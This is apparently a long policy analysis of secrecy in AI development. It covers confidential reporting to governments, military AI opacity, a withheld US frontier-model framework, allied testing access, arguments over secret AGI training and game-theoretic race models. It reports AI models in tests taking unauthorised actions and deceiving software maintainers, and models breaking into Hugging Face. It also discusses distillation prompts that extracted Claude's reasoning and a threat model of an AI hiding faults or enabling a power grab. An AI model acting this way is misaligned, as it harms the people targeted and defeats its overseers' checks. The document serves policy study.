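Suppose *p*, the chance that a company has such a capability, is 20%. If companies report such capabilities half the time, silence lowers that chance only to 11%. If a well-enforced duty made them report 95% of the time, silence would lower it to about 1%, and the planner could spend the money elsewhere. The reporting rate, *r*, may be close to zero for a company that has no agreement with the government and has never released a model, so its silence gives the planner almost no information.

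Several bills would make some reporting compulsory. According to IFP, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover internal models that can greatly speed up AI research without prompting. Neither had become law by early December. IFP also wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year and place staff inside the companies, where they could learn of a new capability without waiting for a report.

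## Official secrecy towards the public and allies

Officials whom a company briefs in confidence usually can't share what they learn with voters or other countries. Governments also hide many military uses of AI, and since August 2026 the US government has withheld the rules it uses to review the strongest American models before release.

### The double black box

Armed forces and intelligence agencies hid their methods long before they used AI, and they can't hide a method from an adversary without also hiding it from their own citizens. The law professor Ashley Deeks argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that AI makes this problem worse. Her outer box is official secrecy about what the government is doing, and the inner box is the opacity of the AI system itself.

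If a military AI system recommends a target that turns out to be a school, official secrecy may prevent the public from ever learning that AI was involved. A member of Congress with the right clearance might find out, but still couldn't learn why the system chose the school if the officials who run it don't know either.

The two boxes weaken the usual checks on a government in different ways:

| Check | Effect of official secrecy | Effect of opacity |
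|---|---|---|
| Legislators | They may not know that AI contributed to a failed strike or an intelligence report, so they don't know what to investigate. | The officials they question may be unable to explain the system's choice. |
| Courts | People rarely sue over a system they have never heard of. | Judges can't cross-examine the system as they would a witness. |
| Inspectors and government lawyers | They see only the programmes they have clearance for. | They struggle to trace the training data, especially when a contractor trained the system. |
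| Press | Reporters depend on insiders who are willing to take a risk. | An insider can reveal that a system exists, but often not why it made a particular decision. |

In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call revealed one such system, called Lavender. Six Israeli intelligence officers told them that the Israeli army had used this AI system to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, although the system reportedly made errors in about 10% of cases. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. The report started a public argument about the system, but families in Gaza still couldn't find out why Lavender had marked a relative.

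Government lawyers face a further problem because engineers make legal choices when they build a system. In the podcast interview *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), Deeks describes an experiment in which 52 programmers wrote software to enforce a speed limit. One group followed the letter of the law, another its intent and a third a detailed specification. Given the same driving data, the groups' programs issued very different numbers of tickets. The programmers had to decide, for example, whether someone who sped twice within a few miles had committed one offence or two. The laws of war leave much more to judgement than a speed limit does, and if a lawyer first sees a targeting system after the military has bought it, engineers will already have made such decisions.

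Deeks wants Congress to treat the riskiest uses of AI like covert operations, which the president must approve and report to Congress. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, doubts the comparison. A covert operation is a separate event, whereas an AI system on a battlefield may run all day and influence thousands of decisions. Congress would have to specify which of those decisions it should be told about, and its members may lack the expertise to judge them. They may also lack the will, since both US parties see AI as essential to competing with China.

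Courts can still act when someone knows enough to sue. In February 2026 the Pentagon began threatening Anthropic because the company would not let it use Claude to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or power autonomous weapons. It later labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which barred the company's products from government projects. A federal judge ruled this unlawful retaliation, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*. Anthropic could challenge the penalty because it knew about it, but people whom the military watches with another company's model, under a contract they have never seen, probably couldn't challenge that surveillance.

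### The unpublished rules for frontier models

The rules stem from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework for early government access and a test of models' hacking ability to decide which models the framework covers. Developers can also work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" that get a model before the public does. The order classified the test but did not say whether officials should publish the framework.

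On 3 August the White House said its AI framework was complete but did not say what it contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went over it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

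Leaked parts of the framework reportedly cover closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a risk to national security. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), a person familiar with the briefing said the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment and limit its own employees' access. Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, and companies that make them didn't know whether they could submit one.

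On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. The letter, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, drew support from across the political spectrum, including from the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen. The signatories accepted that officials might have good reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but wanted them to publish its standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

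Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had already requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued for it on 1 September. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. They included a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The government withheld that document under three of the Act's exemptions, which broadly cover classified information, information protected by another law, and internal deliberations.

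The claim of classification is hard to reconcile with an earlier explanation. In August an unnamed White House official defended the decision by saying that the fact that things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) cites the remark as a sign that the framework was unclassified. Perhaps only part of the document is classified, or officials classified it later, but the public can't check either explanation.

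### Whether the rules need to be secret

The White House has said little in public to justify withholding the framework, but it could make a strong case. If officials published the test, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which hacking skills worry the NSA most. A list of trusted partners would show thieves where to look for unreleased models. Companies may also tell officials more if their dealings stay private, and protecting American intellectual property from adversaries is one of the order's stated aims. Officials can also revise an unpublished framework quickly as models improve, without a public fight over each change.

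These arguments justify withholding the test and perhaps the list of partners, but they are much weaker for the rest of the framework. Adversaries can already read in the order that a review can last up to 30 days, and they would gain little from knowing which officials conduct it or how a company can dispute the result. Officials can also revise a public document quickly if it is voluntary.

Companies may find it hard to refuse voluntary rules, which weakens the argument that the public has less need to see them because they bind nobody. In June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Later that month OpenAI agreed, at the government's request, to limit its new models to partners that officials had vetted. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the framework a "de facto licensing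 regime" in comments quoted by Nolan. The order says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, but outsiders can't tell how much pressure officials apply.

Secrecy also puts companies outside the process at a disadvantage. A small developer that hasn't seen the framework can't prepare a model for review, and customers may prefer models that appear to have government approval. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions. Legislators are also writing AI laws without knowing which rules already apply. In its motion, Protect Democracy included a statement from state senator Josh Becker and argued that California's legislature was about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones.

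Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) warns that officials could use the process to favour some companies and punish others. The ruling on the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gives this concern some basis, although it involved a different dispute and nobody has shown that officials have misused the framework. If the criteria were public, a company treated unfairly could identify which rule officials had broken.

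Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants to give the job to a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". CAISI is already civilian, and it shares some information about models' capabilities with the public, according to Gizmodo.

The administration has been more open about what it expects companies to do. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary promises on internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. In December the White House announced deadlines, including the end of the month for hiring an external auditor, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The public can read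 the companies' promises but not how the government decides which models to review.

### The June bar on foreign users

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the export controls that barred foreigners from using Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to the America First Policy Institute, which supported the decision, officials were worried about the bypass of the models' safeguards and also feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other "countries of concern" would use the models.

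The ban applied to allies as well as adversaries, so a British hospital lost access just as a Chinese spy agency did. Anthropic had cut off all users. On 26 June the Commerce Department let it restore access for selected trusted partners, including their foreign employees. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, citing progress on safeguards.

In July, Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 had taken 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its tests of the model's hacking ability, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to deceive the people who maintain real software.

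### The dispute over British testing

The institute did not get the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic announced that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged in a September letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute lacked access.

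On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request reportedly covered models that the two companies had released that week, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

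A senior US official told Politico that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The White House wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models. A British government spokesperson responded that the risks "do not stop at national borders and no country can tackle them alone", according to Mint. De Zoete said the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. This fits the American account only if US agencies had tested Astra first.

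On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request, so developers could again give the institute models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, who had lobbied for the change, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models.

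Narayan named only one of the models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his example doesn't show that the institute received the models it had previously lacked. As of early December, the October reversal was the latest reported change to the policy.

### What allies lose and what the US gains

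An ally that has to wait for US tests loses time to prepare. If US agencies have to finish before British testers can start, then:

*British testing time before release = time from finished model to release − length of US review*

If a developer finishes a model 40 days before release and the US and Britain both test it from the start, Britain has all 40 days. If the US tests it alone for the first 30 days, Britain has 10, or none if the developer releases the model 30 days after finishing it. The June order lets trusted partners use a model before the public does, which would help any ally that qualified. But when Axios asked in August whether any foreign government would, the White House declined to comment.

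During those days the institute could advise the developer on weak safeguards and warn British organisations about new kinds of attack. AI models can also attack an ally directly. An Australian government website was reportedly among the systems they attacked during tests in 2026.

Allies also lose the chance to check the American results. Suppose US testers would find a certain danger 70% of the time and British testers 60% of the time. If their chances of success are independent, both will miss it this often:

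*0.3 × 0.4 = 12%*

The US alone would miss it 30% of the time. The real benefit is probably smaller because testers in both countries use similar methods and tend to miss the same things. Still, the US and the developers also lose some of this benefit when the US keeps British testers out.

Secrecy gives the US time to repair its own systems before anyone abroad can use the model against them. Fewer people also handle an unreleased model, which leaves fewer opportunities for theft or accidents. The British tests in July are some evidence for caution, since the institute deliberately gave the models internet access and turned off important safeguards. But American companies made similar mistakes in 2026, so the tests are a reason to improve security at every test site rather than to exclude Britain in particular.

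The US also gains bargaining power, because a country that depends on American models has to ask for access. Britain got its access back by lobbying. No source shows that the White House made the request to gain this power, and a short delay for security reasons would have had the same effect.

### Whether allies trust the US less

The best evidence about trust is what British ministers have said and done. Asked whether the new arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He also planned to argue that Britain should develop more technology itself, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. His remark about permanence suggests he doesn't take American access for granted, though a government might want to develop its own technology for economic reasons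 anyway.

Britain has not cut back its cooperation with the US. Narayan described the relationship as long-standing and built on trust, but a minister who had just won a concession was likely to say that anyway. In December, British officials confirmed the newly discovered weaknesses in cryptography a day after US agencies announced them, which suggests that the two governments were still sharing sensitive findings. There is less evidence about other allies. The European Union declined to comment when Axios asked about trusted partners.

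LBC suggested that Britain's wish to lead the writing of global AI rules could keep causing friction, because Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein in the technology. Deeks suggested in the interview with Rozenshtein that allies could make the US more careful. Military partners often see secret programmes that the public can't, and the US might reconsider a risky use of AI to keep their cooperation. Her argument depends on allies having something the US needs and enough access to know when to object. In September 2026 Britain could lobby for access to Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic had announced it, but an ally couldn't do so for a model it had never heard of.

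## Keeping techniques secret to preserve a lead over a rival

Companies and governments also keep secrets to stop a rival from catching up. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for this in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected that within a few years American companies would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people can. He thought their security was so weak that China would get AGI too, and he wanted them to guard their model weights and training methods as carefully as the plans for a new bomber.

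Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, disagrees in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. Both men expect AI to eventually take over AI research and quickly build far more capable AI, which they call an intelligence explosion. They differ on how many people should know when that happens.

Aschenbrenner's argument runs as follows:

1. Training methods and weights are worth more than extra chips.
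2. Rivals can steal them now.
3. A longer lead gives the leader time to make its AI safe.
4. The leader will use that time for safety.

He argues for the first three claims at length but only implies the last.

### Whether methods are worth more than chips

Aschenbrenner estimated that better methods let the same chips do about 10^0.5, or roughly three, times as much each year. If a company's methods are *t* years ahead of a rival's, the rival needs this many times as much computing power to keep up:

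*10^(0.5t)*

A two-year lead is equivalent to having ten times the computing power, and a four-year lead to having a hundred times. He gave the same range for the value of American secrets. By comparison, he thought US export controls had raised Chinese companies' computing costs about threefold. But a six-month lead is equivalent to having only 1.8 times the computing power, so his first claim holds only if secrecy can preserve a lead of a year or more.

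He also expected companies to run out of training text, and thought a rival without the new methods for getting past that limit would be stuck no matter how many chips it had. Weights are even more valuable than these methods, because a thief who has them can skip the training.

In 2026 DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that a lack of chips was what held China back, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. He said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000, and he expected the shortage to last at least three years. Liang may have preferred to blame chips rather than admit to investors that his company lacked ideas. Still, a shortage of chips also limits what a thief can do with stolen weights. Aschenbrenner's worst case is that China steals a model that can do AI research and uses it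 to start its own intelligence explosion, which would require enough chips to run a great many copies of the model.

### Theft, and copying without theft

Aschenbrenner's main example of theft is the case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer. According to the US indictment, Ding pasted Google's code into Apple's Notes app, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. Aschenbrenner thinks Google caught him only because he then drew attention to himself by starting companies in China.

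In 2024 Google rated its own security at the lowest of RAND's five levels, and in 2025 it claimed the second-lowest level for Gemini 2.5. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case from 2025 or 2026 of a foreign government stealing a frontier model's weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because a skilled thief would try to leave no trace and a company that noticed a theft might not announce it.

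There is far more evidence of distillation, or training on another model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September Anthropic reported much larger numbers, which Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) breaks down by company:

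| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | More than 3.4 million | June and July |

Alibaba's operators made Claude reveal its reasoning before answering by adding an instruction to every request, and Alibaba then trained its Qwen models on that reasoning. Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' questions to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers as if its Kimi model had written them.

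These figures come from Anthropic, which loses business to cheaper Chinese models. Two days before Anthropic's report, the US agencies that warned of distillation in September had named six Chinese companies, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry said the American accusation had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

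Nobody has established how much Chinese companies gain from distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from universities into industry (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times). A US official called industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and also credited advances in engineering, algorithms and data.

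Realtid's *Kina har blivit beroende av att kopiera amerikanska AI-modeller*, which draws on The Economist, estimates that Chinese models are three to six months behind the best American ones and would be almost twice as far behind without distillation. Aschenbrenner had expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. The short gap could mean that the secrets leaked, as he predicted, or that Chinese researchers worked out the methods themselves.

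The security measures Aschenbrenner wanted would do little against distillation. He called for data centres cut off from the internet, vetted staff and research in rooms built for classified work. Alibaba didn't need to get into any of those places, because Anthropic sells Claude's answers to the public. When Anthropic launched a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, according to TechInformed.

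To stop rivals from training their models on its model's answers, known as distillation, a developer can hide the model's reasoning, catch the fraudulent accounts or not release the model. According to Interconnects, Google probably hid Gemini's reasoning from users because it feared distillation, although outside researchers had been using that reasoning in their work. Anthropic says its countermeasures have cut the collection of Claude's answers by 90–99% so far but may not keep working. Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking abilities, found Fable's defences too strong and turned to an older model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions only one distillation case involving models as strong as Fable.

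### Whether a lead would make AI safer

Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* supports Aschenbrenner's third claim. If every developer has the same algorithms, only differences in data and computing power separate them, so more of them end up close to the front, and the leader can't pause without losing its place. Bostrom's example is a safety measure that takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a two-year lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead can't. In a close race, a developer is also more likely to fall behind if it uses a safety measure that slows its AI down.

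More developers near the front also means more chances that one of them is reckless. Suppose each has a 10% chance of going ahead without adequate safeguards, independently of the others. With *n* developers, the chance that at least one does so is:

*1 − 0.9^n*

That is 27% for three developers and 65% for ten. Anthropic has also warned that models copied by distillation would lack its safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026).

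If Chinese models are three to six months behind, Bostrom's six-month safety measure would use up the whole American lead. A company's managers also worry more about their lead over other American companies, since if Anthropic pauses for six months, OpenAI can overtake it long before DeepSeek does. Secrecy towards China therefore gives American companies time for such a measure only if they agree to pause together or the government makes them.

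This is also the main problem with Aschenbrenner's unstated fourth claim. He complains that AI companies put speed before security because a company that accepts a 10% slowdown for better security falls behind its competitors. The same pressure would discourage a company from using up its lead on safety work. He thinks only a government-backed project could fully protect the weights, and such a project might face less commercial pressure. But he also expects superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to decide military competition, which would give a government its own reason to hurry.

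OpenAI and Anthropic said in November 2026 that they might slow down. This is some evidence that a company in the lead would use its lead to do so, though a company that delays a release can keep developing stronger models.

### Kokotajlo's case against secret training

Kokotajlo used to think openness about AGI was bad for humanity because he expected it to start an intense race, which a developer would win by neglecting safety or by using its AI to seize power. He now thinks the race is happening anyway and that rivals will go about as fast as they can whether or not the leader announces its progress. He also expects the Chinese government to learn of that progress through spies even if the American public doesn't.

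He predicts that, if nothing changes, a company will hide its first AGI for months while using it to build stronger systems, because its leaders will fear a public backlash, competitors and being shut down by the government. He expects them to tell the White House anyway, because a president who already knows is more likely to treat a whistleblower as a traitor than to investigate the company.

Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the AI was safe. Kokotajlo argues that people can find and fix faults the AI doesn't try to hide as they go along, but once a system is more capable than its developers and has access to their computers, a single fault that it does try to hide could be catastrophic. The people deciding whether to continue would also have taken the earlier risks, so they would want to believe the AI was safe. This problem is likely to be worse for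 safety than for capability because, as Bostrom notes, a developer that overrates its model's abilities soon sees the model fail, but one that overrates its safety may get no warning until it is too late. Outside critics are therefore especially useful for safety work.

Aschenbrenner's plan could make this worse. He points out that only dozens of people at a company need to know the details of a new method, and he wants the company to separate and closely monitor them. That makes the method harder to steal, but also makes it harder for a worried employee to get a second opinion. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety (Conger, *Autonomous Threat*).

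Kokotajlo's second objection applies even if the AI is safe. The few people who control it could use it to take over the US government. They might also do something less extreme, such as asking the AI how to avoid a trial for risks they had taken earlier. He once thought the answer was for good people to build it first, but he now thinks that even good people would be tempted.

### Replies to Kokotajlo

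Readers of the essay questioned whether rivals are already going as fast as they can. One argued that publishing internal test scores, giving researchers access to the models and letting employees talk freely would show competitors which research to pursue and help them raise money. Competitors might learn a lot, because American companies don't spy on one another as the Soviet Union spied on the atomic bomb programme. Another reader answered that investors and people in the industry mostly know what is happening already, while the public can dismiss rumours as hype, so the public would learn much more from an official announcement than competitors would.

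Another objection is that a disclosure rule might mostly pass information from careful companies to reckless ones, if careful companies also tend to have better security. That is plausible for methods, but less so for test scores, which contain little information about how to build the model.

Another critic doubted that openness could prevent a concentration of power, because someone would still have to decide which goals to give a superintelligent AI, and nobody has a good way to combine everyone's wishes into those goals. Kokotajlo concedes that a small group would still make the decisions under his plan. But he claims that outsiders who know what is happening can argue with the group and may be able to stop it from seizing power, which they can't do if they find out afterwards.

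### The Manhattan Project as a test case

Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both cite the development of the atomic bomb in the Second World War, and each has some history on his side.

Aschenbrenner's example dates from 1940, before the Manhattan Project began. The physicist Leo Szilard wanted his colleagues to stop publishing research that might help Germany build a bomb, although Niels Bohr and others opposed secrecy in physics. Enrico Fermi had found that graphite could slow neutrons enough to sustain a chain reaction, and Szilard asked him to keep this secret. Fermi was angry at the request but eventually agreed. Early in 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite wrongly and concluded that it wouldn't work. German scientists had no American result to check his against, so they relied on heavy water, which was hard to obtain. Secrecy therefore helped to steer Germany away from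 a method that worked, but Aschenbrenner's claim that this doomed the German programme is probably too strong, because Germany also spent far less than the United States did.

Kokotajlo's example is the Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, worried that Congress would cut off its enormous budget or investigate its leaders after the war. Nearly all members of Congress learned of it only after the bombing of Hiroshima. The project put less effort into finding Soviet spies. The FBI and army intelligence, which were hostile to each other, divided that work, and Groves later said that his security staff had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions rather than disloyal employees.

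Fewer than one in a thousand Manhattan Project employees spied for the Soviet Union, but they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of them separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which reassured Soviet scientists that the design wasn't an American trick. The Soviet Union copied it for its first nuclear test, in August 1949. The historian David Holloway estimated that spying saved the Soviet Union two to three years. Another historian, Michael Gordin, thinks spying may have saved little time, because Soviet scientists rechecked everything, but made them much surer of success. Even a small gain may have mattered. Stalin backed North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 partly because he thought his bomb would deter the Americans from intervening.

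The Manhattan Project kept its secrets from Germany and most of Congress but not from the Soviet Union, which became America's most important rival. This supports Kokotajlo's prediction that a foreign government may learn what the public doesn't. Better vetting, which Aschenbrenner would want, might have caught some of the spies, but many of the best scientists sympathised with the Soviet Union and the project needed them. Secrecy also gave some people a motive to spy. Ted Hall, one of the most important spies, said he hadn't wanted one country to have a monopoly on the bomb.

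The comparison with private AI companies fails in several ways:

- Nobody could learn to build an atomic bomb by buying access to one, whereas a rival can train a model on answers it buys from an AI company.
- Soviet scientists who had the bomb's design still had to produce plutonium. A thief with a model's weights can run it at once on any suitable chips.
- AI researchers can leave for a competitor. Aschenbrenner heard that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed almost everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior jobs.
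- Groves ran a single project with wartime powers. AI companies compete for investors and staff, so they have reasons to announce what their models can do.
- The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people. If AI does most of the research, a company may need to trust far fewer.

The first three differences make AI methods harder to protect than the bomb's design, and competition makes it harder to hide that a powerful model exists. The last difference could make both the methods and the model's existence easier to hide in future.

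### Guarding methods while disclosing capabilities

Much of the disagreement disappears if a company keeps its techniques secret but not its capabilities. Aschenbrenner's argument requires protecting weights and methods, and a company can do that while telling the public that a model exists and how well it performs on tests. Kokotajlo wants the public to know those things and to see the evidence that the model is safe, but he doesn't want terrorists to have the weights. He admits that he used to think of openness too simply, as a single scale from total secrecy to publishing everything. Bostrom had already distinguished capabilities from techniques in 2017, arguing that people can plan for advanced AI if they know about developers' capabilities and goals, even without seeing the code.

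An announcement can still help a rival, because it shows that something is possible and worth paying for. After the bombing of Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb would work. Days later the US government published the Smyth Report, an official history of the bomb project, partly to make clear which facts the project's former employees could discuss. The report left out important details, but Soviet engineers used it as a general guide and a checklist of problems to solve. A company that announces a new capability may similarly find it hard to disclose only the test scores when investors and reporters ask how the model works.

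If a company announces a capability three months earlier than it otherwise would, a rival that starts work on hearing the news can finish at most about three months earlier. Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically wait three to nine months before announcing a new capability. With Chinese models only three to six months behind, disclosing everything immediately could in the worst case erase the United States' whole lead. The actual loss would probably be much smaller, because a rival that already uses every chip it can get can't just start sooner, though it could move those chips to more promising research. If spies have already told the rival about the model, the announcement would barely shorten the lead.

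Disclosing capabilities also addresses Kokotajlo's fear of concentrated power better than his fear that too few people will check the AI. Legislators can learn from a test score that a model is powerful, but researchers need to use the model to look for hidden faults. Kokotajlo suggests giving at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to internal models. Their conversations with a model could help someone copy it, but Alibaba needed about 43,000 exchanges per account, and a company could limit each researcher to far fewer. The company would also know who the researchers were. But each researcher would add another account that a foreign intelligence service could try to break into.

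## Whether rivals are safer when they cannot see each other's capabilities

Even if a company discloses only what its model can do and keeps its methods secret, the disclosure could make the race more dangerous, because a developer that learns a competitor is close behind may skip safety work to stay ahead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled this risk mathematically and found that teams racing to build the first powerful AI usually take more risks the more they know about each other's capabilities, and even about their own. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that the effect of this knowledge depends on how much luck the race involves.

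### A race that the highest score always wins

Each team in the 2013 model has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and μ (the Greek letter mu), with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level between 0, meaning no precautions, and 1, meaning complete safety. Precautions slow a team down:

*score = capability − safety*

The team with the highest score builds the first AI. If its safety level is 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

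A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The value of μ shows how much capability matters compared with dropping precautions. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions. If μ is 4, a strong team can be almost four points ahead of a weak one, so dropping precautions often can't change the winner. If μ is 0.5, even the weakest team can drop its precautions and overtake a rival that keeps all of its own.

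Armstrong and colleagues looked for the equilibrium, in which no team gains by changing its safety level alone. Suppose there are two teams and neither knows any capability, not even its own. Nothing distinguishes them, so both choose the same safety level *s* and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε (epsilon), the result changes only when the rival was ahead by less than ε, which has a chance of about ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*. The team therefore gains *ε × se/μ* on average. It loses *ε/2*, because it would have won half the time anyway and now runs a slightly greater risk when it does. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss:

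*se/μ = 1/2, so s = μ/(2e)*

If this comes to more than 1, both teams choose complete safety.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*), again up to a maximum of 1. A stronger team takes more precautions because it expects to win anyway.

If both teams know both capabilities, the safety level depends on the leader's lead, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the rival must choose a level just below *s* − Δ. Its payoff is then about *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win. The leader therefore cuts its safety to Δ/*e*, the level at which overtaking stops being worthwhile. At *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead accepts an 80% chance of disaster, while a leader that is a full point ahead takes no risk.

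Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have gives the overall risk:

| What the teams know | Winner's safety level, up to 1 | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | μ/(2e) | 1 − μ/(2e) if μ < 2e; otherwise 0 |
| Only their own | x/(1 + e) | 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + e)) if μ < 1 + e; otherwise (1 + e)²/(3μ²) |
| Both | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(3e) if μ < e; otherwise e/μ − e²/(3μ²) |

With *e* = 1 and μ = 4, for example, the risk when each team knows only its own capability is *2²/(3 × 4²) = 1/12*, or about 8%. The next table gives the risk for several settings, including one with five teams:

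| Setting | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

### Why knowledge usually raises the risk

Suppose two strong teams have capabilities of 3.5 and 3.4, where μ is 4 and *e* is 1. If each knows only its own capability, both choose complete safety, because each knows it is near the top of the range and will probably win. If they learn how close they are, the leader cuts its safety to 0.1 and accepts a 90% chance of disaster.

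With private information, a team takes a risk only if its capability is below 2, so the winner takes a risk only when both teams are below 2, which happens a quarter of the time. With public information, the leader takes a risk whenever its lead is less than one point, however capable the two teams are, and this happens 44% of the time. As μ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close, so the relative gap between private and public information widens.

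Knowing one's own capability also adds risk compared with knowing nothing. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, whereas a team that knows nothing has to choose a single safety level that suits it whether it is weak or strong.

Public information is safer than private information when the maximum capability (μ) and the enmity between teams (*e*) are both 0.5. With private information, a team would need a capability of 1.5 to choose complete safety, so every team takes risks, as a weak team would. The winner's capability averages 0.33, which gives a safety level of 22%. With public information, the winner's lead averages 0.17, and dividing it by the enmity of 0.5 gives a safety level of 33%.

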